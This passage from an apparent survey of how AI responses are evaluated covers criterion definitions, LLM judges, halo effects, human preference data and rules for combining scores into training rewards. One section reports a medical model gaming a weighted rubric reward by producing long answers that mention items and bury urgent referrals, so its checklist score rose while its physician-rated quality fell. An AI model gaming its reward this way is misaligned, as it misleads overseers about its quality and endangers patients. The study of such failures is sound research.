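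Grice proposed his maxims to explain how listeners work out what speakers mean, but evaluators have since adapted them to assess text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) draws on them for a list of ten errors that a rater can mark as present or absent, including factual errors, repetition, self-contradiction and going off topic.

Research on summarising produced another common list. SummEval, a collection often used to test LLM judges, has 1,600 summaries of news articles by 16 systems, with ratings from 1 to 5 by three experts and five crowd workers. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, reproduce its four criteria:

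- coherence: the summary should "build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information";
- consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary;
- fluency: the individual sentences are free of errors in grammar, capitalisation and formatting;
- relevance: the summary contains the important content of the article and nothing else.

Developers of assistants often start from the broader trio "helpful, honest and harmless", which researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. Harmlessness covers people outside the conversation, and the summarising criteria do not. Honesty overlaps with accuracy, although an honest speaker can be mistaken. Helpfulness is nearly the same as the utility being measured, so raters asked to score it still have to decide what makes an answer useful. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform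 Question Answering*, made such criteria concrete by constructing pairs of answers. For helpfulness, they paired a forum answer that had many votes with one that had fewer. For truthfulness, they paired an answer with a copy whose facts a language model had deliberately corrupted. They then trained a scorer to prefer the better answer in each pair.

The same criterion name often means different things in different studies. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three studies from 2020 that all reported "fluency". One gave no definition, one meant correct grammar, and one meant correct grammar and logic. An earlier survey of 165 papers found more than 200 names for 71 distinct criteria. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) reports that half the uses of "coherence" actually concerned relevance,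 consistency or keeping track of the conversation. To compare two published coherence scores, a reader therefore has to find out what instructions the raters received.

Belz and colleagues sort criteria partly by what a marker needs to look at, which helps to separate the four criteria here. A marker can judge coherence from the response alone, but also needs the prompt to judge relevance, facts from outside both to judge accuracy, and some knowledge of the user to judge appropriateness.

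### Relevance

A response is relevant if it addresses the prompt. Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether a response went off topic or included information unrelated to the request.

A simple automatic measure of relevance converts the prompt and the response into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar these are. A response that merely repeated the prompt would get the highest score. Trained scorers can do better if their training data includes irrelevant answers. When Rosset and colleagues trained a scorer on forum votes alone, the data contained very few off-topic answers, because people on a forum mostly answer the question asked. The scorer was poor at picking out the real answers when the team mixed them with answers to similar questions. Adding these mismatched answers to the training data as bad examples raised its ranking score from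 31 to 64 out of 100.

An LLM judge can also mark several aspects of relevance separately. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) judged search results on four aspects. With a small model, the method ranked search systems in nearly the same order as human judges did. It was more lenient than the human judges and gave some credit to results they had marked zero.

Evaluators disagree about whether omissions make a response less relevant. SummEval raters take off marks for both missing content and padding, but Hosking and colleagues' question covers only padding. Answer C would pass their test because it just tells the woman to see a doctor, which isn't off topic. Its mark of 0.3 in the running example makes sense only if omissions lower relevance.

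A strict definition also goes wrong when the user doesn't know what to ask. Some cold remedies contain ibuprofen, and mentioning this could prevent the harm the woman is trying to avoid. She didn't ask about cold remedies, so a rater looking for padding could mark the warning as an error.

### Coherence

A response is coherent if its parts fit together. Belz and colleagues treat good order and good links between the parts as necessary for coherence but not sufficient. People usually rate coherence on a scale after reading the whole text. Programs can count obvious defects, such as text that breaks off or repeats itself, but a response can have none of these and still make no sense as a whole.

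LLM judges agree moderately well with people. Haldar and colleagues had two models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the SummEval summaries. They compared these scores with the experts' using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha for coherence was 0.50 for Gemma and 0.59 for Qwen. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected such comparisons from 70 papers on text generation. LLM judges agreed fairly well with people about overall quality, but the median correlations for coherence and fluency were about 0.4 or lower.

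Haldar and colleagues think that their instructions to the judges may have reduced agreement with the experts on fluency. Alpha was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, so the judges tended to mark down summaries that the experts liked. The instructions penalised errors in capitalisation and formatting, and all the SummEval summaries are in lower case. The crowd workers' fluency ratings also disagreed with the experts', with an alpha of −0.39. When the team trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations, alpha rose to 0.56 and 0.60. The activations therefore contained information about fluency that the judges' marks did not reflect. The classifiers also had an advantage because they could learn from the experts' ratings how experts treated lower-case text.

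Researchers disagree about whether self-contradiction is a failure of coherence. Haldar and colleagues describe a coherent summary as "internally consistent", while Belz and colleagues make internal consistency a separate criterion. Defining coherence as building from sentence to sentence also fails for some requests. Someone who asks for ten pub quiz questions wants them to be unrelated, and a set that built towards a conclusion would make a worse quiz.

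### Appropriateness

A response is appropriate if its tone and manner suit the user and the situation. This is the least settled of the four criteria. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers and found that appropriateness is an especially common criterion in dialogue research, whether the judges are humans or LLMs. In that research, "appropriate" can mean that a reply makes sense after the previous remark, which is close to relevance, or that its tone is right.

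A rater who didn't write the prompt has to guess who wrote it. Hosking and colleagues reduced the guesswork by asking about specific faults, such as refusing a reasonable request, causing offence, or pretending to be a person. Programs can count apologies and warnings, but they can't determine whether a warning was needed.

LLM judges can assess tone, but may give it too much weight. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) used a language model to rewrite good responses so that each version violated a particular criterion, then had LLM judges score them. The judges penalised a sarcastic tone heavily but were fairly lenient about major factual errors. Those judges are now old, but the method is still a useful check on a new judge.

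If "suits the user" means "is what the user would like", the definition fails when users want the wrong thing. Suppose a man with chest pain is sure he has indigestion and asks for something to cheer him up. A light-hearted reply would suit his mood, but he needs a blunt instruction to call an ambulance.

### Accuracy

Accuracy can mean agreement with the facts or agreement with a source. SummEval's "consistency" measures agreement with a source, so a faithful summary of a false article gets the top score. Hosking and colleagues ask about the two separately.

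Checking a text against a source is much easier. Haldar and colleagues print a SummEval example in which the article is about a row between Paul Merson, who wrote a critical column, and the footballer Andros Townsend, who came on as a late substitute. In the summary, Merson is the substitute. Anyone with the article can spot this error, and the experts' median mark for consistency was 1 out of 5. Marking the ibuprofen answers for factual accuracy takes some medical knowledge or a search for official advice. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

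Readers who can't check an answer may hardly notice its errors. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, shown with various indicators of the chatbot's confidence. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of the typical spread of the ratings.

Reward models also have trouble with accuracy. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could tell correct responses from incorrect ones using a reward model's internal representation of them. It succeeded about 65% to 75% of the time across the reward models they tested. The same test for harmlessness gave results from 55% to 91%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models often fail to capture several criteria at once.

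If accuracy means that every statement is true, a misleading answer can get a perfect score. An answer might say that millions of people take ibuprofen, that most of them come to no harm, and that it works well for pain. All of this is true, but the woman could easily conclude that ibuprofen is safe with her tablets. Answer C has a milder version of this problem, since it scores 1.0 for accuracy while saying almost nothing.

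### Why the criteria apply to the whole passage

It would be convenient to mark each sentence separately and average the marks. For a response with sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, relevance to the prompt *x* would then be

R = (1/*n*) Σ *r*(*x*, *s*ᵢ)

Suppose answer A has three sentences that each earn 1, including "Try paracetamol instead." If we add "Paracetamol would be a better choice", the new sentence also earns 1 and the average stays at 1. But the woman learns nothing from it, because she has just read the same advice. To catch this, the mark for each sentence has to depend on the sentences before it:

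*r*(*x*, *s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Belz and colleagues list freedom from redundancy as a separate criterion, and it can only apply to more than one statement. Coherence also needs more than one sentence, because it is about how sentences fit together. Even accuracy can depend on the preceding sentence. For example, "It is the safer choice for you" is good advice after a sentence about paracetamol but bad advice after one about ibuprofen.

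Appropriateness also depends on the user. A paragraph about "nephrotoxicity" and "renal perfusion" might be ideal for a pharmacist but useless to the woman with high blood pressure. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, two raters can imagine different users, score the same response differently, and both be right.

### Fixed lists and criteria for each prompt

SummEval uses the same four criteria for every summary, while the benchmark BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for each task. A fixed list takes less work to write, and it lets a developer compare models across thousands of prompts and report, for example, that a new model is more coherent but less accurate than the old one. But its criteria have to be general enough to fit every prompt, so they can miss what matters most for a particular one.

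For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might have three lines: the answer warns that ibuprofen can interact with blood-pressure tablets, it offers an alternative, and it asks which tablets she takes. If we count A's advice against ibuprofen as a warning, A meets two of the three and misses the third because it didn't ask about her tablets, an omission that none of the four general criteria reveals. But B and C both meet none, so a dangerous answer and an unhelpful one get the same score. To separate them, the rubric's author would have to anticipate the mistake and add a line about false reassurance. Marks from different rubrics are also hard to compare, because meeting two of these three lines is not necessarily as good as meeting two of three lines about a sonnet. Rubrics and general criteria both still need a rule for combining the marks.

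*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests whether LLM judges follow the stated meaning of a scale when its direction changes. The results for SummEval and BiGGen-Bench were broadly similar. They suggest that judges apply a criterion more reliably when they can check it against something outside the response, such as a source text. If so, giving the judge reference material may help a developer more than switching between fixed and specific criteria.

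A fixed list of criteria also works better when the criteria are described more fully. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed prompts made LLM judges' scores for chatbot responses considerably more consistent. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale helped a little, but moving to a 7-point scale did not consistently help further.

### Halo effects

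Separate criteria are useful only if markers can keep them apart. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone affects judgments of their individual qualities. SummEval's crowd workers seem to have had this problem. Their marks for the four criteria were so closely correlated that they were almost interchangeable, whereas the experts' marks differed more between criteria.

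Hosking and colleagues demonstrated a halo effect by showing raters some responses that the models had written for a different prompt. The raters reported more factual errors in these responses, even though being irrelevant did not make their statements less true and the instructions told raters to judge factual errors regardless of the prompt.

Tone also affected how many factual errors crowd workers marked. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowd workers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully marked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive responses. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found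 fewer. Across all the responses, assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better responses may also sound more assertive.

A weakness of this experiment is that the instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a cleaner way to vary tone by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely" while leaving the rest of the text alone. It treats the effect of tone as well established by earlier work, in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers.

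*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became less able to recognise errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. If that holds generally, human accuracy scores will become less reliable as models write better, unless raters have the time and means to check facts.

LLM judges also show halo effects. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays. A good writer tends to do well on every criterion, so some correlation between marks is legitimate. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained after allowing for essay quality and judge severity. When a judge gave all its marks in one response, a common impression affected them all, and requesting each mark separately halved this halo. A comparison in which people and models marked the same tests found no credible evidence that the models' halo was stronger than people's.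 An initial, less close comparison had suggested that it was at least as strong as that of trained human raters.

Scoring each criterion separately takes more computation, because the judge has to read the text once per criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still makes this its main method, citing the halo effect. Developers can also tell a judge what to ignore. For example, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs its fluency judge not to penalise false or implausible claims.

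A judge whose scores show a halo effect may still be able to tell the criteria apart. Haldar and colleagues found that each SummEval criterion had its own set of associated features inside Gemma and Qwen. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more of these features responded to bad summaries than to good ones. This may be partly because three of the criteria definitions consist largely of faults to penalise.

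### What people say they value and what they reward

Criteria are usually chosen because they sound important, but people may not reward the same qualities when they rate actual responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, makes it possible to compare the qualities people say they value with the ones they reward. Participants first rated on a slider how important various attributes of AI responses were to them, then wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. Participants then rated their favourite response on the same attributes and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

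*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings, in which 1,396 people judged responses from 21 models. It used the seven attributes that appeared in both the survey and the later feedback. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100, factuality at 89 and fluency at 87, but reflecting their own values at only 54.

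The team then computed twelve features of each response. Seven were text proxies for the surveyed attributes. The other five, including length, had not come up in the survey. Their model for the rating was

rating = conversation + Σ β*ₖ* *xₖ* + model + position + error

*xₖ* is the value of feature *k*, and β*ₖ* is its weight. The other terms account for differences between conversations, between the models that wrote the responses, and between positions on the screen. Each weight therefore describes how ratings varied with its feature among responses to the same prompt, in points per standard deviation.

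| Feature | How the team measured it | In the survey? | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity between the embeddings of prompt and response | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusal language | Phrases that refuse or say "I am an AI" | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | No | +1.93 |
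| Coherence | Absence of cut-off text, invented dialogue and repetition | Yes | +1.58 |
| Caution, as a proxy for safety | Phrases expressing caution | Yes | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey had not asked participants about it. Which model wrote a response and where the response appeared on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text proxies for features in the survey raised this to 22.6%, adding the five features the survey left out raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The features the survey left out therefore explained at least as much of the variation as the text proxies for those it included.

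The weights also depended on the request, so a single set would not suit every conversation. Length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. In controversial conversations, people penalised refusals less and gave relevance less weight.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who said an attribute mattered more to them also gave it more weight in their ratings. They found no clear sign of this with the text proxies. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute's stated importance raised its weight by 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

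The result changed when they scored each model on each attribute using the average perceptions of other participants. In an analysis that included several measures, the average increase in ratings was 0.85 points with these scores and 0.00 with the text proxies. For example, people who cared relatively more about factuality tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as factual. The effect disappeared when the team deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute. So people's stated priorities are somewhat related to their ratings, but a poor measure of the attributes can hide the relationship. The effect is still less than one point on a 100-point scale. The perception scores also describe whole models rather than individual responses, and a model that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others.

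The text proxies are poor measures. The proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so it would give the false sentence "Paris is the capital of Peru" credit for its two capitalised words. It had almost no association with how factual people thought a response was. People thought longer responses were more factual, which fits the evidence on halo effects, although longer responses may also have contained more information. Phrases expressing caution had no clear association with perceived safety. Chen and colleagues had no independent scores for correctness, so the study can't show how strongly people reward accuracy itself.

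The data come from late 2023, which limits how well the weights apply to current models. Defects such as cut-off text and invented dialogue are probably rarer now, so the same measure of coherence might barely distinguish between today's responses. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, and the median in the analysis was 57. The weight for length therefore mostly reflects a preference for short answers over very short ones, and does not show that people prefer 1,000 words to 500.

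Participants' specific requests were a better guide to how much weight they gave length than their general priorities were. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But the reasons people gave for choosing a response closely matched how they perceived it and had little to do with its measured features. Someone may sincerely say she chose an answer because it was informative without noticing that she tends to find longer answers informative.

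People also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length and several other features, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate each person's weights well. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information improved this by only 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model with no personal information improved it by 1.11.

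## Combining the criteria into one number

Answer A beats answer B on accuracy and loses to it on the other three criteria, so the four marks alone don't say which is better. To rank the answers, or to train a model on them, a developer needs a rule that turns the marks into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *xᵢ* is the mark on criterion *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rule is compensatory, meaning a high mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on another. With equal weights, B's three perfect marks more than make up for its dangerous mistake. The other columns of the table apply three alternative rules to the same marks.

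| Answer | Sum with equal weights | Product | Minimum | Sum, if accuracy is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, advises against | 0.825 | 0.448 | 0.7 | 0.825 |
| B: long and warm, wrongly "safe" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.4 | rejected |
| C: "see a doctor" | 0.70 | 0.162 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

A developer who wants to keep the sum can give accuracy more weight. B leads A by 0.233 on average across the other three criteria and trails it by 0.6 on accuracy. If accuracy has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, A wins when 0.6*w* > 0.233(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 28%. This threshold depends on the marks. A rater who noticed that most of B's sentences were true might give it 0.7 for accuracy, and then A would win only if accuracy had more than 44% of the weight.

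### When a weighted sum is justified

Multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision theory that deals with options judged on several criteria, gives an exact condition for when the scores on those criteria can be added. Peter Fishburn set out this condition in 1965 in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, which observes that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence between criteria, often implicitly.

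The condition is additive independence. Take two criteria, accuracy *a* and coherence *c*, each with a high level and a low level *a*₀ or *c*₀. One gamble gives an even chance of an answer that is high on both or low on both. The other gives an even chance of an answer that is high only on accuracy or high only on coherence. Each gamble offers the same 50% chance of high accuracy and the same 50% chance of high coherence. The criteria are additively independent if the person is always indifferent between two such gambles, whichever levels we choose. Indifference means that

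*u*(*a*, *c*) + *u*(*a*₀, *c*₀) = *u*(*a*, *c*₀) + *u*(*a*₀, *c*)

and moving one term across gives

*u*(*a*, *c*) = *u*(*a*, *c*₀) + *u*(*a*₀, *c*) − *u*(*a*₀, *c*₀)

The right-hand side is a term that depends only on accuracy, plus a term that depends only on coherence, minus a constant, so utility is a sum. Conversely, if utility is such a sum, both gambles have the same expected value.

Text easily fails this test. Suppose a woman on blood-pressure tablets will take a painkiller only if an answer persuades her to, and only coherent answers persuade her. As before, taking paracetamol is worth 4 to her, taking ibuprofen −5, and taking neither 0.

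| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 0 |
| False | −5 | 0 |

The first gamble is worth (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 and the second (0 − 5) / 2 = −2.5, so she is far from indifferent between them. Coherence adds 4 when the content is true and subtracts 5 when it is false, because a muddled falsehood does her no harm. No fixed weight for coherence can be right in both cases.

An extra term can fix the formula. If *a* is 1 for true content and 0 for false, and *c* is 1 for a coherent answer and 0 for an incoherent one, then *U* = 9*ac* − 5*c* reproduces the table. If *a* is the probability that the content is true, coherence helps the woman only when *a* is above 5/9, or about 56%. Ralph Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) derives general formulas of this kind from a weaker condition, utility independence, and treats the plain sum as a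 special case. This condition requires that a person's preferences among gambles on one criterion stay the same at every level of the others. The woman's preferences violate even this condition, since she prefers more coherence in a true answer and less in a false one.

A developer who only wants to rank outputs can use an additive score under a weaker condition. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes this condition, which requires that trade-offs among some of the criteria don't depend on the levels of the rest. It fails here too, because the score would have to reward coherence in true answers and penalise it in false ones, which an additive score can't do.

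There is still a practical case for adding. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, report that weighted sums approximate other models rather well, provided that more of each criterion is better. They also point out that testing the conditions rigorously would require people to rank complicated options consistently, and that the judgment is split up because people can't do this. This defence applies to a set of answers that are all accurate, where extra coherence can only help, but not to a set that includes B.

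### Products, minimums and gates

Multiplying the marks lets a low mark on one criterion scale down the whole score, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The product ranks A only slightly above B. If B's accuracy mark were 0.45 instead of 0.40, B would score higher, at 0.450 to A's 0.448. The ranking also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every original mark leaves the gaps between them unchanged but puts B ahead, by 11.2 to 11.0. A developer who multiplies marks therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as "no use at all", while a sum ranks the answers the same way wherever zero is. A product of marks between 0 and 1 also cannot rank a convincing falsehood below a muddled one, since both get zero.

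The minimum scores an answer by its worst mark. A's lowest mark is 0.7, for appropriateness, and B's is 0.4, for accuracy, so A wins clearly. Using the minimum assumes that marks on different criteria are comparable, but few patients would agree that 0.4 for tone is as bad as 0.4 for accuracy. It also ignores every mark except the lowest, so an answer with 0.7 on all four criteria would tie with A despite being less accurate.

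A gate rejects any response that scores below a set minimum on one criterion, and the weighted sum ranks the rest. A minimum of 0.5 for accuracy rejects B. The result then depends heavily on scores near the minimum. If a judge gave B 0.5 for accuracy, B would pass and rank first with 0.875.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring responses more probable. Their model answers questions about images, and their rubrics label each criterion essential or additional. After rescaling the scores within each group of responses, they give a response zero if

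- it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or
- it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.

Any other response gets the weighted sum, unless it has a basic format fault, such as repeating itself in a loop. If we apply the gate directly to the ibuprofen marks with only accuracy essential, it rejects B. If relevance and coherence are essential too, it also rejects C for its relevance and A for its two marks of 0.8. All three answers then score zero, which gives training no signal about which was best.

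Yu and colleagues' method raised the model's average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to as much as 78.2. Training that checked only the final answer reached at most 77.4, and Yu and colleagues' method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on each of three training sets. However, their method also changed how the criteria were scored, using a program to check them exactly wherever possible, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

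### The Inada-inspired transformation

A gentler alternative to a gate is a concave function, which makes improvements count for less as a mark rises. Raising a mark from 0.2 to 0.4 then adds more than raising it from 0.8 to 1, so an answer with one very low mark scores lower than one with even marks and the same total. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases its function on the Inada conditions from economics. If bread meets these conditions, more bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less than the one before. The benefit of another loaf shrinks to nothing as the supply grows and becomes enormous as the supply runs out.

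They transform a score *r* before adding it to the others:

T(*r*) = *u*(*r* − τ + 1) if *r* > τ

T(*r*) = β(*r* − τ) if *r* ≤ τ

where *u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln *c* when γ = 1. The threshold τ is the lowest acceptable score, β sets how steeply the penalty grows below it, and γ sets how quickly the returns diminish above it. With β = 1 and γ = 0, T(*r*) is simply *r* − τ and the rule is an ordinary sum again. The formula follows the Inada conditions only loosely, since its slope below the threshold is the constant β and never becomes infinite.

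With τ = 0.5, β = 2 and γ = 1 for every criterion, B's accuracy contributes 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2, and each of its perfect marks contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The totals are 1.11 for A, 1.02 for B and 0.44 for C. A ranks above B because of the penalty β; with β = 1, B would score 1.116 and A 1.113.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Google's Gemma 2B, a small model. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, transformed only the harmlessness score, and added the two scores together. They chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 after searching over a few settings. An LLM judge then compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the model trained with the transformation won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so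 the gain in harmlessness didn't make it less helpful.

Tests that removed one part of the formula at a time suggest that the steeper penalty contributed most of the benefit. Without the diminishing returns, the model still had win rates of 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. Removing the steeper penalty instead made the model avoid answering, which lowered its win rate on helpfulness to 7%.

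The results also depended on the threshold, τ. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness score instead, moving τ from −3 to 0 with the other settings fixed increased the helpfulness win rate from 13% to 62% in validation. Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, a developer has to find a workable threshold by trial and error.

### How training exploits a weighted sum

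Much of the recent work on these rules concerns rubric rewards. An LLM judge checks a response against each criterion in a rubric, and the developer turns the verdicts into a reward for training, most often with

*R* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / (sum of the positive weights)

where *sᵢ* is 1 if the response meets criterion *i* and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the developer cuts off results below 0 or above 1.

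*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what a model can learn from such a reward. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical questions and scored its answers in two ways on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. The checklist score used criteria specific to each question, of the kind rewarded in training. The second score, which the study calls "appropriateness", used criteria written by physicians and never used in training, such as whether the answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care. "Appropriateness" here covers much more than suitable tone. An LLM judge produced both scores.

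| Reward used in training | Checklist score | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the study's own method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

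Training on the weighted sum raised the checklist score and more than halved the other score. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two LLM judges that were given no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

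This happens because a sum gives each criterion a fixed weight, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as the right decision about whether to go to hospital, and the reminder is much easier for the model to produce. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

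Length alone doesn't explain the damage, because answers 42% shorter did almost as badly on the physicians' criteria. Changing the weights didn't help. Changing how the criteria were combined, without rewording any of them, recovered about a third of the loss.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer receives a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two with probability 0.2, independently. Learning to meet the third then adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the group's weight on average. If those probabilities are 0.9, it adds 81%. The model therefore gains very little from meeting one easy criterion if it rarely meets the others. Each group also has a failure condition,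 such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

The all-or-nothing rule was not essential. A version that gave partial credit within groups scored 36.3 on the physicians' criteria, and a single overall mark from the judge did as well as ProRubric. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results did worse. However, an overall mark doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

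None of the rules brought the score on the physicians' criteria back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so answers with more material still score higher, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. In a comparison across four fields, training on a weighted sum lowered this second kind of score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study does not explain the improvement in writing.

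### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Sorting criteria into groups treats everything in a group alike, but often one criterion matters only if another holds. Credit for using evidence well makes little sense if the evidence is false, and a penalty for omitting a medical caution should apply only to an answer that gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark such dependencies in each rubric before training. Their method, GEAR, then discounts a criterion's score *pᵢ* according to the criteria it depends on:

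*qᵢ* = *pᵢ* × Π [*qⱼ* + (1 − *qⱼ*)λ*ⱼᵢ*]

The product runs over the criteria *j* on which *i* depends, *qⱼ* is the adjusted score of each, and λ is the share of *i*'s credit that remains if *j* fails completely. λ is 0.6 if *j* is a weak prerequisite, 0.2 if it is a strong one, and 0 if *i* doesn't apply unless *j* holds. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

For the ibuprofen answers, we could make accuracy a strong prerequisite for the other three criteria. B's accuracy of 0.4 gives a factor of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so its perfect marks on those criteria each fall to 0.52 and its overall score drops from 0.85 to 0.49. A and C have perfect accuracy and keep their scores of 0.825 and 0.70. This method captures how the value of coherence depends on truth better than a fixed weight does, but it still never gives coherence a negative value.

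Lv and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with three rules and tested them on medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning. The average scores were:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates on the same dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases that weren't ties. The dependencies themselves mattered, since rewiring them at random did slightly worse than ignoring them. Writing the conditions into each criterion and summing as usual averaged 70.2 across both models, about halfway between the plain sum and GEAR. A developer who can't change the formula can therefore get part of the benefit by rewriting the rubric.

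Strict gates did worse than no gates at all, which seems to conflict with the success of Yu and colleagues' method. Lv and colleagues suspect that strict gates remove deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. On human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit from criteria whose conditions held, while strict gating kept 23%. Yu and colleagues gated only on criteria marked essential and had a program check many of the answers exactly. A gate is probably safer when it depends on a few criteria that the judge can check reliably.

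### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

A developer who gives two criteria the same weight may assume that they count equally. They don't if the judge separates good from bad responses more sharply on one than on the other. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as

Δ = (average score of responses that meet it) − (average score of responses that don't)

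and show that its effective weight is *w*Δ. Suppose a judge gives coherent answers 0.9 on average and incoherent ones 0.1, but gives accurate answers 0.7 and inaccurate ones 0.5. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so with equal weights coherence counts four times as much as accuracy. Something like this is likely when judges can't check facts, because they may then rate wrong answers almost as highly as correct ones, as the readers in *When Should I Trust This?* did.

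The obvious correction is to divide each criterion's score by its gain. Fan and colleagues tried it using the correct labels, which a developer would rarely have, and it made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. To explain this, they split the difference between two responses' scores into three parts:

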